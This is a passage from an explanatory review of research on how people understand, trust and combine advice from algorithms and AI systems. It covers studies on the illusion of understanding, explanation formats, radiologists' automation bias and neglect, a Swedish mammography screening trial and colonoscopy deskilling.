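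| Decision | Human, rated straight away | Human, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Scans for arthritis | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having people write explanations almost eliminated the difference between judge and algorithm, reducing it from 1.39 points to 0.19. The difference between recruiter and algorithm only shrank from 1.77 to 0.80. The instructions told people to write "GAP" wherever they couldn't explain a step, which may be one reason these drops were larger than Cadario's.

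A falling score doesn't prove that the original one was wrong. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that people who had tried to explain how a zip works then claimed to know less about how snow forms. So trying to explain anything may make people more modest about their knowledge in general. Modesty alone doesn't obviously account for the bigger drop in scores for human decision-makers, although those scores also started higher. A stronger test would compare people's explanations with what judges and radiologists actually do.

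### Why humans seem easier to understand

Bonezzi and colleagues think people feel they understand a judge because they imagine how they themselves would decide and assume the judge does much the same. Psychologists call this projection, and people do it more with others who seem similar to them.

In one experiment, 400 people read either that ordinary people find it easy to assess a defendant's risk or that they find it very difficult. Neither version contained information about judges, but people who read that the task was easy rated their understanding of the judge at 4.64, compared with 3.76 for those who read that it was difficult. The two groups rated their understanding of the algorithm about the same (3.96 and 3.99).

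In another experiment, some participants wrote about how they differed from a radiologist or an algorithm, then rated how well they understood the one they had written about. This lowered the radiologist's score from 4.17 to 3.25, slightly below the algorithm's 3.51 after the same exercise. How close people feel to a decision-maker's reasons therefore depends partly on ontological distance. A judge seems easier to understand because she is another human, even to people who know nothing about how judges assess risk.

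Projection can also favour algorithms. Bonezzi and colleagues point out that someone who would be tempted to hire people like herself may expect a recruiter to do the same, and trust an algorithm more. But across four studies with 3,121 participants, *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions* (Demirdag, 2022) found that people trusted human decisions more than algorithmic ones, even though they thought the human decisions were more biased. This preference for human decisions disappeared for tasks where emotion seemed irrelevant, such as handling data.

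### What a diagram does to willingness

Cadario and colleagues also tried to make the algorithm easier to understand. In two experiments, some participants saw a diagram of how the doctor or algorithm makes the diagnosis. In the algorithm's diagram, the patient photographs a mole, and the software compares the picture with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles and classifies the mole as high-risk if it closely matches the cancerous ones. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to use the service. The averages below come from Cadario's poster.

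| Experiment and provider | Understanding without diagram | Understanding with diagram | Willingness without diagram | Willingness with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment, doctor | 5.31 | 5.79 | 5.18 | 5.32 |
| One experiment, algorithm | 4.20 | 5.71 | 4.61 | 5.31 |
| Other experiment, doctor | 5.20 | 6.15 | 5.73 | 6.07 |
| Other experiment, algorithm | 4.50 | 5.92 | 4.66 | 5.49 |

In one experiment, the diagram made people equally willing to use the algorithm and the doctor. In the other, people who saw it said they understood both almost equally well, but about half of the original gap in willingness remained. So some of the resistance must have another cause, such as the worry that a machine will overlook what is unique about a patient.

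The team also bought Google advertisements for SkinVision, an app that assesses moles. One version stated only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added that it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. Google showed the advertisements 14,013 times over five days. People clicked on the first version 3.29 percent of the time and on the more detailed one 6.36 percent of the time. Clicking on an advertisement doesn't show that someone would rely on the app's diagnosis, but the people who saw these advertisements were searching online for their own reasons rather than imagining a mole as volunteers in a study.

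The diagram would also describe an app that compared moles in the same way but often got them wrong. It gives no error rate and doesn't show which similarities count. Nobody asked participants to explain the algorithm after they saw the diagram, so their new confidence that they understood it may be no better founded than their confidence that they understood the doctor. They may have become more willing to use the algorithm because they now had the same illusion of understanding about both.

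A list of the facts behind a decision could be more useful. A refused applicant, for example, could use it to spot a wrong figure for her debts. In one study about a loan application, Demirdag found that giving people access to the relevant inputs raised their trust and their satisfaction with the decision. But trust and satisfaction don't measure whether people would spot an error, and a satisfied applicant has less reason to look for one.

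### Seeing inside a pricing model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make better use of a model whose workings they can see. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, they asked 1,250 people in the United States to estimate what apartments in New York City had sold for. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. A control group had no model to help them, while everyone else also saw a model's prediction.

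The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact by a fixed amount of money and adds up the results. Each bathroom, for example, added $350,000. For some participants, the model used only floor area and bathrooms, and for others it used all eight facts. Some saw these dollar amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded price in almost every case. Differences in people's behavior therefore came from how the model looked rather than how good its predictions were.

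After ten practice apartments with feedback, participants moved on to twelve new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. This produced three measures, all in dollars:

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own estimate|

prediction error = |actual price − participant's own estimate|

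Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $900,000, but it predicts $1.1 million. Her simulation error is $200,000. She then estimates that the apartment sold for $1 million, so her deviation from the model is $100,000. It actually sold for $1.2 million, so her prediction error is $200,000. A small simulation error suggests that she knows how the model works, but a small deviation means only that she followed it, which is sensible when the model is about right and a mistake when it is far off.

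People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with its workings hidden. Following it more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where people with a model were more accurate than people without one but less accurate than the model itself. They reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-fact model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

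### The one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments were traps. One was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not account for the balance between bathrooms and bedrooms. It added $700,000 for the invented apartment's two extra bathrooms, as much as it would for a large family home, so its prediction was far too high.

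People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. On the real two-bathroom apartment, the two groups did not differ reliably in how far they departed from the model, but those who saw the formula misjudged the actual price by more. In both cases, they could see on their screens that the model added $350,000 per bathroom, which should have made them ask who would pay that much for a second or third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment.

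The same thing happened when 750 new participants did the task with prices divided by ten, so unfamiliarity with New York prices does not explain the result. In both experiments, people who saw the eight-fact formula found the model's predictions for ordinary apartments harder to guess, strayed further from them and made larger errors than people with the other three versions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. This supports their explanation, although the note left participants with less to notice for themselves. If a designer could flag every case that a model will get wrong, fixing the model would be better than adding notes.

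In another experiment with 1,000 people, participants estimated every price before learning there would be a model. Those who saw the formula then corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had in the first two experiments. Perhaps estimating first helped them notice the strange layouts. But this experiment also had a shorter practice round and mixed the traps in with the other apartments, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of estimating first. As before, a visible two-fact model had no more influence than a hidden eight-fact one, this time measured by weight of advice.

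Participants in these experiments received a flat fee regardless of accuracy, so they had little reason to study a formula. They were also members of the public, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms immediately. The results are still evidence against the assumption that anyone who can see how a model works will recognize where it fails.

### Reasons for a single answer

A pricing formula describes a whole model, but many explanation tools give reasons for one result at a time, for example by highlighting the words that led software to classify a review as positive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that earlier studies that found such explanations helpful had used an AI that was more accurate than the people it advised, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more often. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were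 right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, but they would have been right 87 percent of the time if they had copied every AI answer.

Bansal and colleagues used AI systems about as accurate as their participants. They had 1,626 people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, whether or not it came with explanations. But adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only how confident the AI was. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the overall change was small.

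In a pilot study, highlighting the words supporting both answers weakened this effect, perhaps because it kept people from stopping at the first persuasive sentence. Bansal and colleagues then tried showing the case for the other answer only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, returned to skin cancer and added written explanations from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images. They asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without an AI's help. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Participants saw its prediction either alone or with a heat map of the areas that mattered most, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons. The middle columns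 show how much people's accuracy changed with each type of help, in percentage points.

| What came with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall | AI accuracy at which the help breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a confidence level | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Prose | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

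The last column is the loss when the AI is wrong divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. Prose was best overall, but mainly because the AI was right 83 percent of the time. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, prose would have made them about four points less accurate than with no AI. The extra harm from prose, compared with a bare prediction, is only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035).

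Dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, even low-quality written explanations helped people more than low-quality heat maps or similar images did. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent paragraph gives people a complete story without the effort of interpreting a heat map. A phrase like "irregular border" can also change how people see an ambiguous photograph. The researchers add that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, and that newer models may have different effects.

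With the AI's help, these people were right 75.8 percent of the time on average, while the AI was right 83.3 percent of the time. They rejected a lot of good advice and still accepted enough bad advice to do badly on the photographs that the AI got wrong. Their trouble was choosing when to follow the AI, not simply trusting it too much, and the explanations didn't help them choose.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs, and wrong advice did little to lower their accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's view that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while other people use the explanation to form their opinion. That may be right, but the physicians' first diagnosis, made without help, was correct only 11.5 percent of the time,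 so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy much.

### Thinking first

If people accept explanations too readily, one remedy is to make them think before they see any. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues of "cognitive forcing" designs, some of which make people wait before the AI's explanation appears. These designs made people less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was wrong or right. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by asking users would probably pick one that works less well.

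Xu and colleagues compared people who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer with people who saw the AI's answer first. The two groups' final diagnoses were about equally accurate. Among physicians given prose explanations, however, seeing the AI's answer first raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the AI was right. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Their results support this more as a way to keep judgments independent than as a way to make them more accurate.

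Independent judgments may still be worth having. A second opinion is useful because it can differ from the first, and a hospital that wants a doctor to catch a machine's errors needs her to form her own view. She will also ignore some good advice, which matters more if the system is much better than she is.

### Making the answer cheaper to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues develop the idea, which also came up in the cockpit experiments, that people skip checks to save effort. In a simple version, a person checks the AI's answer if

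chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and a person earns a dollar for each mistake she catches. Checking an answer is then worth 20 cents on average. If the effort of checking feels equivalent to losing 30 cents, it makes sense for her to accept the answer unchecked. An explanation that reduces that effort to the equivalent of 10 cents makes checking worthwhile, but one that takes as long to read as the problem takes to solve gives her no more reason to check than before.

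In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In an easy maze, explanations did not change how often people accepted a wrong answer. In harder mazes, people who got explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who got only the AI's prediction. Simpler explanations reduced these errors more than complicated ones, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one paid more. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

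This helps explain why explanations did so little in Bansal's experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading an explanation of a comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question. The theory also fits the apartment-price results, although Vasconcelos and colleagues did not study them. The formula helped people work out what the model would predict, but not what a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is worth.

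A maze is a favourable case because anyone can check a proposed route by following it and seeing whether it hits a wall. A diagnosis based on a photograph of a mole is harder to check. If the explanation is that the mole has an irregular border, a person without medical training has to look at the same photograph and decide whether the border is irregular, which was part of what she didn't know how to do. It might be easier for her to check the diagnosis with a biopsy or a dermatologist than with an explanation.

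Another way to learn when to rely on a system is to see how its answers turn out. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at speed-dating events would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI's. Some saw which facts most influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple, and some learned after each prediction what the couple had decided.

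Ahn's participants did not reliably give more weight to the AI's advice when they saw which facts mattered, but they did when they learned the outcomes. But in the 2015 admissions experiment, seeing outcomes had turned people against the model, perhaps because they couldn't decide case by case whether to use it. Neither kind of information made Ahn's participants much more accurate. Learning the outcomes led some of them to go beyond the AI's advice and others to move away from it, especially after they had followed the AI and it had done worse than their own first prediction.

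### Does statistical knowledge help?

A good explanation may be of little use to someone who can't interpret it. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports a survey of 1,921 people from 20 countries who answered 14 questions about statistics and read 12 short stories about algorithms. Six stories involved low stakes, such as an app recommending a restaurant, while the rest involved more serious matters, such as hiring, court decisions and the brakes of a self-driving car. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they would be to trust and recommend each algorithm.

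People who knew more statistics trusted algorithms more when little was at stake and less when a lot was. The published coefficients imply that a person who got every statistics question right would rate the serious uses about 0.6 points lower than a person who got none right, and the trivial uses about 0.6 points higher. A general liking or dislike of algorithms can't explain both differences. One explanation the survey paper favours is that people with statistical training know that a method with high average accuracy can still fail badly in individual cases.

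This may be good judgment, but the survey can't confirm it because the stories had no right answers, and participants never had a chance to follow a good algorithm or reject a bad one. Their average age was 26, and the researchers recruited them through social media, so the results may not apply to the people whom courts and employers assess. People who know statistics may also differ in other ways, such as their education or the jobs they apply for.

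Half of each participant's stories included a sentence of explanation, which had little effect on trust by itself. But the sentence about the restaurant app, for example, mentioned only that the algorithm "relies on clustering learning methods" and had been highly accurate. Most people wouldn't understand the first part, and the second doesn't explain how the app works. The survey is therefore poor evidence against explanations in general, though it suggests that companies gain little from using technical vocabulary.

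### Should algorithms have to explain more than people do?

Lawmakers have begun to give people rights to an explanation of automated decisions. Judges, recruiters and doctors usually have no duty to explain theirs, according to Bonezzi and colleagues. In three experiments, they also found that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. They ask whether we hold algorithms to too high a standard. If an opaque algorithm makes fewer mistakes than a doctor, rejecting it for lack of an explanation means more misdiagnosed patients, and the doctor might not give an explanation either.

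Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), suspect that critics expect too much of algorithms partly because those critics overestimate how transparent people are. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), reply that some situations call for more transparency from an algorithm than from a person.

The experiments on the illusion of understanding give Zerilli and his co-authors some support. If people rate a judge as easier to understand only until they try to explain her decisions, that feeling is a poor reason to hold her to a lower standard. Human explanations can also be sincere but wrong, as with the pilots who remembered warning signs that had never appeared. Some of the doctors interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* thought that human decisions, including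 those made in their own profession, lacked transparency just as AI decisions did.

But a higher standard for algorithms can be justified even if people aren't transparent either. A mistaken rule in a risk score can harm defendants in every court that uses it, whereas a judge who makes the same mistake harms only the defendants in her own courtroom. A neural network may also make strange errors that no human expert would. And transparency is sometimes easy to provide, as when a bank publishes the points table it uses, which it couldn't do with a loan officer's private reasoning.

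The reply to the argument about scale is that an algorithm's ability to handle many cases also makes it easier to test. A hospital can run a diagnostic system on thousands of old scans in an afternoon and count its errors, which it can't do with a doctor. If the system does well, a patient may have more reason to rely on it than on a doctor who gives a fluent explanation. But its error rate won't help her if she suspects a mistake in her own case.

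The kind of transparency needed therefore depends on who will use the information. Seeing the pricing formula made ordinary users worse at catching a large mistake, but an auditor with time to test odd apartments could have used the formula to find the same mistake before anyone relied on its prices. A loan applicant needs the facts the bank used about her, in a form she can compare with her own records. A paragraph of explanation could satisfy a general demand for explainable algorithms without helping either the auditor or the applicant.

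Equal treatment could also mean asking more of people. A hospital could have its doctors write down which features made them call a mole harmless, then compare those notes with the biopsy results. The hospital would learn something about its doctors' reasons that it couldn't learn from their patients' trust or the doctors' own confidence.

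## Medical images: specialists who follow bad advice and discount good advice

Radiologists are better equipped than patients to use a diagnostic algorithm, because they see the same image as the software, have spent years learning what to look for, and can reach a diagnosis on their own. In experiments, their expertise helps them resist bad advice, but they still follow a lot of it, and they make too little use of advice that is better than their own judgment. These results suggest that epistemic distance is not mainly a lack of expertise.

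### Mammograms with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

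| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' practice, were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still misgraded over half of these mammograms. At these rates, an inexperienced radiologist would grade about 25 of the 40 mammograms correctly, a very experienced one would grade 28 or 29 correctly, and someone who copied every suggestion would get 28.

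The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. That mistake sends a healthy woman for more tests, whereas the opposite mistake can leave a cancer untreated.

The experiment had no condition without advice, so the 60-point drop between right and wrong advice among inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. If they would have graded 60 percent correctly alone, right advice added about 20 points and wrong advice took away about 40. The experiment also included only five very experienced radiologists, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong 12 times in 40.

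Senior readers did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine people, three at each level of experience, looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent. Among the very experienced, it stayed at 63 percent. Dismissing a mark on one artery may be easier than deciding between neighboring categories for a mammogram, but three senior readers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

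Software can also mislead by giving no warning. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI missed some cancers. In those cases, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71 to 39 percent, and readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. These are omission errors, like those of the students in the flight simulator. The eye movements suggest that the readers had searched less, rather than seen the evidence and dismissed it.

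A doctor can read an image correctly and still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainee radiologists chose a BI-RADS category and decided how to manage the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, they changed the patient's management to match it in 19.4 percent of the cases they had categorised correctly. A hospital that monitored only the categories would miss these mistakes.

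In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests several safeguards, including showing the system's confidence level and teaching people how it reaches its results. A larger experiment gave radiologists something close to both.

### Chest X-rays and a better algorithm

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used CheXpert, a real system from 2019 that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each of several conditions. They explained to radiologists how it worked and how well it performed, and showed them 50 examples of its output. Only 16 percent of participants later said they thought it was inaccurate.

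The 227 radiologists then assessed X-rays of past Stanford patients. They saw some X-rays alone, some with CheXpert's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history (such as lab results and the doctor's notes), and some with both. They used a slider to rate how likely each condition was. The main analysis covers two broad conditions: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

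Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues treated the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer. The specialists could be wrong, but the main results were similar under several other definitions of the right answer.

CheXpert was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved radiologists' answers about 18 percent closer to those probabilities but did not make the answers more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced the average error by 4 percent. CheXpert improved radiologists' answers when it gave a condition a probability near zero and made them worse when it gave an intermediate probability.

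Someone who used information perfectly would never be worse off on average for having more of it, since she could always give it no weight. To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared their answers with a formula for combining evidence:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

Odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 20 percent equals odds of 0.25. The strength of the evidence is how many times more common the AI's reading is among patients with the condition than among patients without it. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and she includes in the strength only what the AI adds to what she already knows.

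To estimate b and d, Agarwal and colleagues needed each radiologist's answers about the same patient with and without AI. They had 33 radiologists in Vietnam assess 60 patients four times, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without AI and then with it. The researchers then used machine learning to estimate how likely a condition was for each combination of the radiologist's and CheXpert's probabilities, which showed how far the radiologist should have adjusted their own probability after seeing CheXpert's.

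The formula fit best with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave CheXpert's evidence much less weight than their own. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a condition, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI has independent evidence with a strength of 16. Her odds should rise to 0.25 × 16 = 4, or an 80 percent chance. With the estimated weights, she would move only to 38 percent. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also finds automation neglect.

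### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also treated CheXpert's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. This mistake helps explain why CheXpert sometimes made them worse. Automation neglect alone can't explain it, because giving CheXpert too little weight would only make the improvement smaller.

For example, suppose that 20 percent of patients like this one have fluid in the lungs, and that a hazy patch is six times more common in those who do. A radiologist sees the patch and multiplies the odds of 0.25 by 6, which gives odds of 1.5, or 60 percent. The software detects the same patch and also reports 60 percent. If both estimates rest on the same information, the software's report adds nothing new, and she should stay at 60 percent. But if she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies by 6 again, which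 gives odds of 9, or 90 percent.

The radiologists' two errors partly cancel out. With the estimated weights, a radiologist who starts at 60 percent would move to about 69 percent. She gives the software only a quarter of the weight it would deserve if its evidence were new to her, but because the evidence is not new, she should have stayed at 60 percent.

She can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose the software reports 40 percent instead, and half of past patients with this pair of readings had fluid in the lungs. She should lower her estimate from 60 to 50 percent. But 40 percent is twice the usual rate, so if she forgets that the software's figure was based on the same patch she saw, she may take it as further reason for suspicion. With the estimated weights, she would go up to 65 percent.

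In 22.5 percent of assessments, treating the readings as independent implied a revision in the wrong direction, and access to CheXpert made radiologists less accurate. Access helped most in another quarter of assessments, where treating the readings as independent led radiologists to revise in the right direction but not too far. Gains and losses across all the cases nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy didn't improve.

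Another possible explanation is that radiologists fear lawsuits over missed diseases, so they let software raise their suspicions but never lower them. Agarwal and colleagues reject this explanation because radiologists did lower their estimates when CheXpert was confident that a condition was absent. However, the researchers did not plan their tests of the formula in advance. They also leave open whether radiologists reason badly or simply misunderstand what the AI's numbers mean. Training might fix a misunderstanding, though telling participants that CheXpert used only the X-ray was evidently not enough.

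### One profession, both failures

The radiologists in Dratsch's study seem to have relied on software too much, and those in Agarwal's too little. These results are compatible, because a person who moves partway towards every piece of advice follows wrong advice too much and right advice too little. Dratsch's results contain both errors. When the software's suggestion was correct, even the very experienced radiologists chose a different category nearly a fifth of the time.

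The two experiments also presented advice differently. Dratsch's radiologists began with ten correct suggestions in a row, and each suggestion was a single category that they could only accept or reject. Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability and could adjust their own by a few points. Dratsch measured what happened when the advice was wrong, whereas Agarwal's weights are averages over all the advice, most of which was good.

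Individual radiologists also differ widely. In Agarwal's experiment, 48 percent of radiologists improved with CheXpert. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in their ordinary work, across more than 100,000 scans, as a hospital system introduced FDA-approved software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the software reported, and others accepted almost all of them.

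Radiologists as a group rejected 30 percent of the clots the software reported at first and 12 percent by the second year. Agreement rates alone can't show whether they learned that the software was usually right or stopped checking it so carefully. It is mildly reassuring that patient mortality did not change and that diagnostic speed stayed stable even though each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled.

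### Sorting images in the Swedish screening trial

If specialists have trouble combining the software's opinion with their own, a hospital could divide the work instead. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which X-rays should go to CheXpert alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist with CheXpert. Very few belonged in the last group. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, radiologists would handle only about half of the cases of suspected cloudy lungs, mostly without AI. RSNA (2025) reports that one of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the cardiologist Eric Topol also argue in an editorial for separate roles.

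MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, is the largest test of a new division of work between radiologists and AI. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, AI software called Transpara sorted mammograms into those that one radiologist would read and those that two would read, and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) gives the software version as 1.7.0. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two radiologists without AI.

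*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, and others grew afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes the trial's earlier results on detection and workload.

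| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. If workload means the number of readings, 100 mammograms needed about 112 readings instead of 200, so a second radiologist read only about 12 of the 100.

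Gommers and colleagues aimed to show that the new arrangement would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 percent. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a plausible range from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so they narrowly met their target. The trial does not establish a reduction, although ecancer reports that AI reduces these cancers by 12 percent.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because many of the extra cancers found with AI would not have appeared before the next screening. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Finding the extra cancers early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and treating those would do more harm than good. Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

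The trial gives strong evidence that the whole arrangement found more cancers with much less work and without raising more false alarms. It can't show how much radiologists trusted or relied on Transpara, because Gommers and colleagues compared groups of women rather than radiologists' responses to right and wrong advice. The workload would have fallen even if every radiologist had ignored the marks on the images, because the protocol's designers had already decided to rely on the software's sorting.

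Sorting may still affect how radiologists read images. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) warns that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call women back when more of the images in a batch show cancer. MASAI's equal specificity rules out a large overall rise in false alarms, but radiologists could have become more suspicious of some images and less suspicious of others.

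MASAI also divided the work differently from the way Agarwal and colleagues recommend. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that software could safely clear women by itself. Many patients would object to software doing this even if it were safe.

### Does regular use wear skill away?

A specialist can check software only while she can still read images without it. If regular use of AI weakened that ability, she would gradually end up having to trust the software, as a patient does. Most of the evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on live video of the bowel. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

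According to HMP Global Learning Network, Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies performed without AI before they began using it, and in 22.4 percent of those performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advises against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

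Newer evidence is more encouraging. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors used a system called GI Genius. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
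|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, once the researchers had adjusted for differences such as patients' age. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but they found neither a lasting improvement nor a loss of skill.

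The two studies reach different conclusions, but both sets of results are consistent with a moderate drop in detection. Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 percent after exposure to AI, with a plausible range from 11 to 47 percent. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7 percent, with a range from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. The Norwegian results are least informative about beginners, who may have the most to lose, because three of the seven beginners did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after giving up the software.

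## Bail decisions: judges who override a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home before trial or waits in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, or demand money as bail. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that many states give judges an algorithm's prediction of whether the defendant will cause trouble before trial. Judges can ignore the prediction, and they often do.

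### From a criminal record to a recommendation

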